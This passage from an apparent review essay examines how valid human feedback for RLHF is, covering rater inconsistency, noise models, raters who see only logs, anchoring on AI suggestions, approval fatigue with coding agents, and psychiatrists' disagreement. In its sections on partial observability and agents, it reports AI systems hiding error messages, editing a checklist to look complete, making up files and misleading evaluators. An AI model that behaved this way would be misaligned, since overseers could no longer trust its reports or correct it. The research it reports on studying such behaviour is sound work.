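That also casts doubt on the finding that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average score was −0.65. But raters who score near the top of the scale have little room to vary. Dividing by each rater's overall variance corrects for this only partly, because a strict rater can give the maximum to everything in the serious themes and still spread out scores elsewhere. The 13 points are also the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average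 by about half that, not by the "over 13 points" given in the abstract.

The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. In the analysis the appendix describes, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reversed the whole pool's verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the figure comes from.

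Even if the figure is right, it shows only that the choice of raters affects the verdicts. The new verdicts are not necessarily better, since nobody checked them against outcomes. Nobody trained a reward model on the filtered ratings either, and Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether doing so would improve the model.

### Asking the same people again

A planned repeat test gives a better idea of how stable ordinary choices are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one reply "much better", and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The test was small, but the researchers did not pick the pairs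 for inconsistency, and the participants were judging replies to their own questions.

With a repeat rate of 68%, raters might have a weak preference on every pair and pick their favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or they might have a perfectly firm preference on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). In the first case every comparison is informative, while in the second almost two thirds are non-attitudes. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish them, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both cases. The difference becomes obvious only with many more answers. With ten answers per pair, all ten would match for 11% of pairs in the first case and 36% in the second.

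People's general views about how AI should behave seem more durable. When Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and showed them what they had written on the subject, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people tend to accept a view when told it is theirs. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people chose between two chatbot replies and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as though they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of these trials. One praised the accuracy of a reply they had rejected, which called Lucifer a planet.

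Wu's result means that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a rater had a settled preference. The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary. Participants saw only one reply on the explanation page, and some of their explanations fitted the reply they had really chosen.

The PRISM ratings contained some signal. Kirk and colleagues trained a model on the pooled ratings and compared it with three others in blind tests. Returning participants chose its first reply in 28.5% of trials, compared with 22% for the same model without that training. The trained model had learned partly to write longer replies, and it had also become more inclined to agree with the user. People's preferences for length and agreement may be among their most stable.

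### What consistency checks can detect

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. Each measures how often a rater's answers match when the rater is asked the same thing in two ways. On a 100-point scale, answers can count as matching if they differ by at most 15 points.

| Check | What changes | What a mismatch suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Only the time | The rater has no opinion | Careless reading, or a real change of mind |
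| Reword | The wording, but not the request | The rater formed a preference from the wording | The two versions differ in substance |
| Reorder | The position of the outputs | The rater is choosing by position to save effort | The outputs are almost equally good |
| Compare related items | The item, but not the value at stake | The rater has no coherent position | The items differ in a way that matters to the rater |

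The simplest way to check whether a rater's judgments are stable is to show the rater some items twice, which is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Adding 5% repeats to 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random on obvious cases but too few for finer distinctions. A rater who gives the same answer 68% of the time in the long run will usually match on between 50% and 85% of 20 repeats by chance, so a developer who dismissed everyone below 60% would lose many ordinary raters.

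Rewording needs more care because the second version must make the same request, and the PluriHarms pairs show how easily people can disagree about whether it does. Reordering is easier because researchers can randomise positions. Kirk and colleagues randomised the positions of replies from four models and found that people ranked the rightmost reply first 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position didn't matter. The effect is real but much smaller than with the stockings, perhaps because the replies, unlike the stockings, differed from one another.

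A rater who consistently answers a different question, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", passes the repeat check and the other three. Such a rater gives the same judgment whatever the order of the outputs and treats related items the same way. Rewording "Is this helpful?" as "Does this assist the user?" won't reveal the problem if the rater reads both the same way.

Stable differences of this kind seem to exist. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. One annotator chose "neutral" most often, another "contradiction". A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time from the average of 50. The annotations included the explanations, so the classifier may have relied on writing style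 as much as judgment. Still, a developer who looks at labels one at a time could easily miss a habit that 50 labels would make obvious.

Finding out what raters mean by "helpful" takes other methods, such as interviews or *differential item functioning* analysis, which looks for items that two groups treat differently even when their judgments are otherwise similar. Detailed instructions can prevent some of the confusion about the term, but they also change what the ratings measure. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) point out in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then present the results as human preferences.

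### Whether a better noise model would be enough

The best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that reward modelling already allows for inconsistency. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the worse answer some probability of being chosen, and a developer can add a separate consistency parameter β for each rater or item. On this view, developers don't need to decide whether a rater really has a preference, because the model can estimate each answer's value.

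If raters without an opinion choose at random, the raters who have one still determine which answer the reward model ranks higher, though the gap in scores comes out too small. If those without an opinion all choose the longer answer, they share the same error, and more labels won't remove it. How raters choose when they have no opinion therefore matters more than whether they have one.

Working conditions could produce shared errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful annotation work may push judgments persistently in one direction, but it offers no data on this.

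Label errors can also do more damage when the two answers are close in quality. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set. The smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 23% of comparisons when the reversed labels were for the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, and on 40% when they were for the closest pairs. Raters are likely to be least sure about close pairs, but the test is harsher than real indecision because Wu reversed every label in the group, while an undecided rater picks the worse answer only about half the time.

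Horter and colleagues show what a richer noise model can do about errors that lean one way. They had a language model estimate the probability *D* that a cognitive bias had influenced the chosen answer, and then set

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. One of their examples is Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. After reading about a politically active woman called Linda, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Because *D* depends on the answer and not just the question, a rater who avoids the trap keeps a high β.

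This can reverse a majority. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, if *D* is 0.8 for the biased answer and 0.2 for the correct one, β is about 0.05 for the biased answer and 0.95 for the correct one. The correct answer then counts about 20 times as much, so it comes out ahead even if three in four raters were wrong. In the main experiment, biased labels outnumbered correct ones by three to one. A model trained with β fixed at 1 gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, while a model trained with β varying by response did so 67.6% of the time. The original model, before this training, was correct 42.4% of the time.

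But the new information came from the language model that detected bias, not from the raters. Horter and colleagues simulated the raters' labels, and every question had an answer they treated as correct. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model detected at least 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where it did little better than guessing.

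The method is therefore a good way to combine human labels with a reliable outside check, when one exists. It helps much less with the reply about Kanye West, where neither 87 nor 54 is the correct score. Using a detector to treat one of them as biased would replace the rater's opinion with another opinion. Horter and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism, and say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This limit is sensible, but it excludes most of the value-laden questions on which Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to form their preferences while answering.

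## Whether raters can see and check what they judge

A rater can honestly report a stable opinion and still reward the worse output because they couldn't see part of what the AI system did. This happens more often as systems do more of their work in the background. An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files, and the person judging it often sees only a summary or a log.

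### Judging from a log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what an AI learns through RLHF when raters see only part of what it does. In one example, an agent has to install two programs, and the rater compares runs by reading a log. If the second installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the agent can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages. A rater who sees no message about the second program doesn't know whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, they give a hidden failure better feedback than a visible one.

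The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that choices depend on how good the two outputs are. Lang and colleagues replace this with how good the rater expects them to be. Let G(s) be the true value of a run s, meaning everything that happened in it, and let o be what the rater observes. B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to run s after seeing o. The run's apparent value is the average of G over all the runs that could lie behind the log, weighted by those probabilities:

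V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

The rater then prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)]). A developer who trains a reward model on these choices in the usual way recovers the apparent value, so the system learns to produce runs that look good.

Suppose an honest run is worth 6 but looks worth 5 because its log contains an alarming warning. A second run is worth 4 but looks worth 7 because it hides an error. At β = 1, the rater prefers the second run with probability σ(7 − 5), or 88%. If the rater could see both runs in full, the probability would be σ(4 − 6), or 12%. Adding raters who read the same logs in the same way doesn't help, and consistency checks don't detect the problem.

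### Hidden errors and long logs

Lang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the rater's estimate of a run's value. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true value, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. They use these errors to define two ways a trained system can go wrong, compared with the best possible system.

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the trained system more, on average, and it looks better to them than the best system does.
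- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the trained system less, but it is really worse than the best system. It gives up some real value to make a better impression.

| Run | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Run that hides an error | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Honest run with a very long log | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |

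In the last row, the agent does the same work as in the first but prints every detail. The rater now knows what happened, but reading the log subtracts half a point. At β = 1 the rater still prefers this run to the first 62% of the time, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

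They prove that if the system RLHF favours is not one of the best systems, it must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that a given run always produces the same log and that the best system doesn't look equally good to the raters. Apparent value minus true value equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The favoured system looks better than the best one but is worse, so this difference is larger for the favoured system, which must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation. In the example, the difference rises from −1 for the honest run to 3 for the run that hides an error. Overestimation rises by three points and underestimation falls by one, so the second run meets both definitions, even though it explains nothing.

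Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. The faults would disappear if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent tends to behave, because their errors would then average out. But training changes how the agent behaves, so what raters learned about it earlier may no longer be true.

### Working back from what the rater believed

If a developer knows what raters believed they saw, it may be able to correct for what they couldn't see. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that this approval is good evidence that the raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball. A developer who knew what the raters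 thought they saw could reward grasping instead of the position that fooled them.

Their method describes a run by a few features that matter to the rater. Say there are two, finishing the task and hiding an error, and the developer wants to know how much the rater values each. One log convinces the rater that the agent finished, but leaves a 20% suspicion that it hid an error. The rater scores it 5. Another log leaves a 60% suspicion and gets a score of 1. If finishing is worth *a* and hiding an error is worth *b*, then

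a + 0.2b = 5 and a + 0.6b = 1,

so *a* is 7 and *b* is −10. The developer now knows that a finished task with a hidden error is worth −3, although no rater ever knowingly judged one.

This works because the two logs produced different mixtures of beliefs. If the second log had left the rater 50% confident that the agent finished and 10% suspicious that it hid errors, it would have scored 2.5, and the second equation would only have repeated the first. The values 7 and −10 would fit, but so would 4 and +5, which would reward the agent for hiding errors. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when raters' beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur. Otherwise some ambiguity remains however much feedback the developer collects.

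Lang and colleagues had found the same limit for comparisons. In their installation example, a successful installation of the second program produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Raters' choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases. A reward model could give success with suppressed messages an enormous score and still fit every choice, as long as that average stayed the same.

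Lang and colleagues also tested belief-aware training on simulated raters in four small versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while belief-aware training did in three cases, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. The developer knew the raters' exact beliefs, which isn't possible with people. If there is no ambiguity to begin with, small mistakes about beliefs cause only small errors in the result, but nobody can list everything that a person believes about a long computer log. Lang and Forré therefore look for a model of beliefs that only has to be broad enough to include the true one. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but did not test this.

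### What raters expect the system to be capable of

Even a rater who sees everything that happened may have to guess what would happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the detour is better if it sometimes swerves. A rater who overestimates how well the car drives will prefer the cliff road, and training may then teach a car that swerves to take it.

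In their model, a rater judges each action by how well things would go if the system then behaved as the rater imagines. Ideally, raters imagine roughly the best system that this round of training can produce, which may be far from perfect. If a rater's estimate of one action's value is off by δ from that ideal, the trained system's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can lower that reward by up to 10 points. The proof assumes that raters never choose at random and that the system learns a separate action for every situation.

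Dandekar and colleagues then simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.4 on average if the simulated raters knew this, and −8.5 if they thought it never moved at random. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it scored higher with raters who thought it never did (3.1) than with raters who knew the truth (1.5).

They also showed people pairs of driving-simulator clips, one of faster driving and one of more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third watched nothing. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did, but neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used 138 of 259 participants and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary ratings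 could be smaller. The clips raters see first may still influence their later judgments, and developers could use this by first showing raters what the current system can and can't do.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

When raters can't check an answer themselves, they may rely on what they know about the system that produced it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always correct.

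In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model on its own answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants gave a first estimate, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it. On the question the model got wrong, only 72 of the 192 participants (38%) finished with the right answer, which is worse than guessing. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had argued for the right answer rather than its own.

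The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and participants were right about 74%. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who confirmed any one of GPT-4's claims became more confident in its conclusion. A $15 bonus for each correct answer in the second wave did not prevent this.

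Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer, and averaged 73%. So seeing GPT-4's answer made little difference to average accuracy, but it may have made people's results more alike. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, more than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but greater similarity would be bad for training data, because a majority vote can't remove mistakes that raters have all taken from the same AI.

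The effect can be even stronger on subjective questions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who mostly labelled quotes from group conversations about Covid and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes using a set of 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without AI suggestions, the majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Workers in one of these groups knew the suggestions came from an AI.

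GPT-4's suggestions didn't save workers time, although workers felt more confident. Unanimous support for GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% in the group whose screens already highlighted them, so a developer who measured only agreement would think the data had improved. The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Workers without suggestions found four quotes in which someone based a decision on data, while workers who saw suggestions as plain text found 19.

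Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against those from workers who had seen its suggestions. The second score was higher because the workers had copied some of those suggestions into their labels, not because GPT-4 had improved. The task is subjective, so the independent labels aren't necessarily right either, but only they are evidence of what people think without an AI's suggestions.

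### Training that makes mistakes harder to see

If raters reward whatever looks right to them, training can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. As Lang and Forré recount, Wen and colleagues showed this with human evaluators in 2024. The evaluators had too little time or knowledge to check answers to questions and programming tasks, and models trained with RLHF misled them into overestimating the models' performance. In the same year, Denison and colleagues reported that a language model had edited a file so that a checklist looked complete to a simulated evaluator.

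More recent research has looked at agents, whose reports are harder to check than single answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experiments in which agents concealed that they couldn't do what they had been told. Some gave unsupported results, some replaced an unavailable source with another, and some made up files. A rater who read only the final report could easily have marked these runs as successes. One remedy is to compare the agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, at least for a sample of runs.

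### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents make many judgments that could become training data. Before running a command or changing a file, the agent asks for permission, and the user clicks to approve or refuse. Someone training a model on these clicks would naturally treat an approval as a judgment that the action was right.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about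 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 1 in 100 commands is dangerous, and that reviewers approve 86% of the dangerous commands and 97% of the safe ones. An approval then lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 1% to about 0.9%, while a refusal raises it to about 4%. Approvals therefore give almost no evidence about whether a command is safe, though refusals give some.

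Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the study to support replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. But independent research also finds that people often approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. So selecting careful people isn't enough, since someone who reviews code carefully may still approve commands without checking them.

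Sometimes even an attentive user can't tell what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that uninformative requests for approval contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and the request shows only its name. As in Lang and colleagues' installation example, the user approves what the action appears to do.

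In many cases nobody judges the action. The same analysis attributes 80 reports partly to users who had turned off permission requests. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and in August 2026 Anthropic made automated checking the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. If a developer treated every action that went ahead as approved by a person, much of the data would come from settings and software.

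In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than agreement, so designers shouldn't read them as stable preferences. They also recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. For example, when a user blocks a command that deletes old files, a single click doesn't record whether the user wants the agent to delete them more carefully or leave them alone.

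### Telling scrutiny from a click

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, states that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The evidence on attention adds a fourth condition for treating an approval as a considered judgment.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it doesn't |
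|---|---|---|
| The person could see what the action would do | The request shows which files or data would change | The request shows only a command or the name of a script |
| The person knew enough to spot a mistake | They catch errors planted in this kind of action | They catch errors in code but miss them in commands |
| The person was paying attention | They still catch planted errors late in a session | They spend the same few seconds on simple and complex actions |
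| The person could refuse | They sometimes refuse, and the agent finds another way | A saved rule approves the action without asking |

Planted errors are the most direct test, because the developer knows the right answer. They also show whether users approve the agent's work because it is good or because they aren't paying attention, which an approval rate can't show. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and tracking review times, but caution that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

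Users' approvals of plans are probably better evidence of their intentions than their approvals of commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and the user decides on it before the agent has done the work. The 39% rejection rate doesn't show that people notice dangerous plans, but it suggests that many of them read the plans and have an opinion. Clinicians who accept nearly every recommendation raise a similar problem to users who approve nearly every command, since their approval may say little about what they think.

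Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on unexamined approvals could also make the problem worse. If tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans more readily, a system trained to win approval will produce more of them, and users will have even less reason to look closely. They describe this as a risk but did not measure it. Lang and colleagues' model predicts the same thing under its assumptions, because the system learns whatever raises apparent value.

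### How far AI assistance can help

The case for giving raters AI assistance is strongest when the assistance shows them more of what happened and leaves the judgment to them. A program can search a log of thousands of lines for suppressed errors, list the files that a command would delete, or check a summary against the record. When a command could discard unsaved work, Anthropic's automated check first looks up what would be lost, and a request for approval could give a person the same facts.

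Arguments can also help raters notice when a model is wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They moved less toward the model's own answer than the other half did, and they were right significantly more often when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, at 73% against 69%, and their probability estimates were less accurate overall. The other half mostly trusted the model, which helped them because it was right three times out of four. Which group's judgments are better for training depends on the purpose, but judgments meant to correct a model are most valuable where the model is wrong.

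In the second study, half of the freelancers received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made no difference overall, and in the first wave people who had it did slightly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert. The questions were not especially good at directing people to the mistakes in GPT-4's own answer.

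An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging. People who could consult a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that the successful participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. This strategy improves accuracy only when people know things the model doesn't, which happens less often as models improve, and the copied answers add nothing to the training data.

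In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Studies have found that debate helps judges more than hearing from a single model that is assigned the right answer only half the time. But real models are right more often than that, so it is harder for debate to do better than trusting them. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern leading model in which any such method did better than consulting a model that chose its own answer. The most successful participants in their first study often caught the model contradicting itself, which won't work on a model that is wrong but consistent.

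A rater could also ask the system about the parts of a run that the log leaves out. Lang and colleagues note that this would bring the rater closer to seeing everything, but it requires a way to get truthful answers from the system, which was an unsolved problem when they wrote. A more practical option they mention is to combine many cheap judgments based on partial information with fewer expensive ones based on the full record. In the earlier example, a rater with the full record would have given the run with the hidden error a 4 instead of a 7. A developer who had a random sample of runs scored both ways could estimate how much partial information misleads raters, and for which kinds of run.

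When assistance gives the rater a verdict, the developer may be collecting the software's judgment instead of the rater's. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment, or 89%. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, or just under 90%. If the labels are meant to record whether a command is dangerous, the software's are clearly better than the testers'. A rater who follows them adds almost no information, and the result is really AI feedback submitted by a person.

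A developer can keep the human contribution separate by asking for the rater's own answer before showing any AI output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies answered first and still moved toward the model's answers afterwards, but their first answers were recorded before the model could influence them. In the first study, those answers were only 55% accurate. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of 101 such people would be right about 84% of the time, more often than the model, but people without training are likely to share misconceptions about specialist questions.

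## When expertise makes feedback more valid

Hiring specialists can help when people without training share misconceptions about a specialist subject, but how much it helps depends on what the specialists have had a chance to learn. A cardiologist may be excellent at reading heart traces but no better than anyone else at predicting how a stranger will react to a chatbot's advice.

### Two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition

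The psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed how often intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition is often right. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that some cues reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

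Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, using cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Experts in one large study did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because nobody can predict such events.

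People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a rater whose only feedback is whether other raters agreed may learn any mistake the others share.

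Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among test pilots, livestock judges and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and psychiatrists. Physicians and nurses appeared on both lists. Experts also can't reliably tell which of their intuitions are sound, so asking raters how confident they are won't reliably identify their valid judgments.

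Applied to the judgments that AI developers collect, the two conditions give roughly these results:

| Judgment | Are there reliable cues? | Does the rater learn the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer judges whether code will run | Yes | Within minutes |
| A programmer judges whether code will be easy to maintain | Some | Months later, if at all |
| An annotator judges whether a reply breaks company policy | Yes, if the company applies the policy consistently | Quickly, if staff review the work |
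| A crowdworker judges unfamiliar medical advice | Yes, but this rater doesn't know them | Almost never |
| A psychiatrist judges whether a reply will help an unknown user | Few | Almost never |

These conditions apply to intuition. A pharmacist doesn't need to have seen patients bleed to know that warfarin and ibuprofen are a risky combination, because other people have done the research. A rater in the last two rows may still give a valid judgment by looking up the evidence, if there is any.

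Even skilled experts are inconsistent, and a statistical model can sometimes remove the inconsistency. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. A reward model trained on one expert might improve on that expert in the same way, although it would also copy any mistake the expert made consistently. Training on records of outcomes may be better where they exist. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, statistical predictions were more accurate than clinicians' in 63, about equally accurate in 65, and less accurate in 8.

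### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Mental health is a hard case for expert feedback, because mistakes can be fatal and their effects may take months to appear. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree on what makes a good chatbot reply. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered each message, producing 360 replies.

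Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote it. They had first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. The table shows how well they agreed. By a common rule of thumb, an intraclass correlation (ICC) below 0.40 is poor.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
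|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

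Averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would make the scores more reliable. If others disagreed as much as these three, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take about 8 psychiatrists for active listening and about 32 for boundaries.

"Boundaries" refers to how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI system. Alpha falls below zero when scores for the same reply differ more than scores drawn at random from the whole dataset. This can happen even if raters don't rank replies in opposite orders. If one rater always gave a 4 and another always gave a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither rater preferred any reply to another. Something similar happened here, where Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

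This difference in level matters less if the developer trains on comparisons, because each comparison comes from one person. But if the developer turned these scores into preference pairs, about 85% of Rater C's pairs on boundaries would be ties, so Rater C's strict standard would have almost no influence on the trained model.

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where scores differed from the three raters' average by 0.60 and 0.57 points, although their table shows marginally more disagreement on hallucinations. Disagreement was lowest on ADHD, at 0.46 points. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but a gap between opposite ends of a list of ten topics is more likely to look significant by chance. It is fairly safe to conclude that the psychiatrists did not agree more when the stakes were higher,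 which is worrying.

The low ICCs on the two harm factors don't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists would disagree about a terrible reply, because an ICC can also be low when the items are all similar. Rater C's average scores for severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78. The paper's methods section says that 5 is always the best score, which would mean that Rater C found nearly all the replies safe. But the results section says that higher scores mean more harm, and treats Rater C as the psychiatrist most worried about harm. The methods section's version is more plausible, since otherwise nearly every reply from four leading models would have been extremely dangerous.

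### What the psychiatrists said

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't. Expert B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a user who gets a safe but cold reply may not come back. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually doesn't know.

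The interviews explain the scores on boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and few replies did. Expert A gave a high score if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent but different clinical philosophies, so training the raters further would not remove it.

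The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for the other factors. The psychiatrists explained their ratings afterwards, and Wu's experiment with swapped chatbot replies showed how easily people can justify a choice they didn't make. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their ratings would have been. And each philosophy was represented by only one person, so the study can't separate the effect of emphasizing culture from Rater C's habits.

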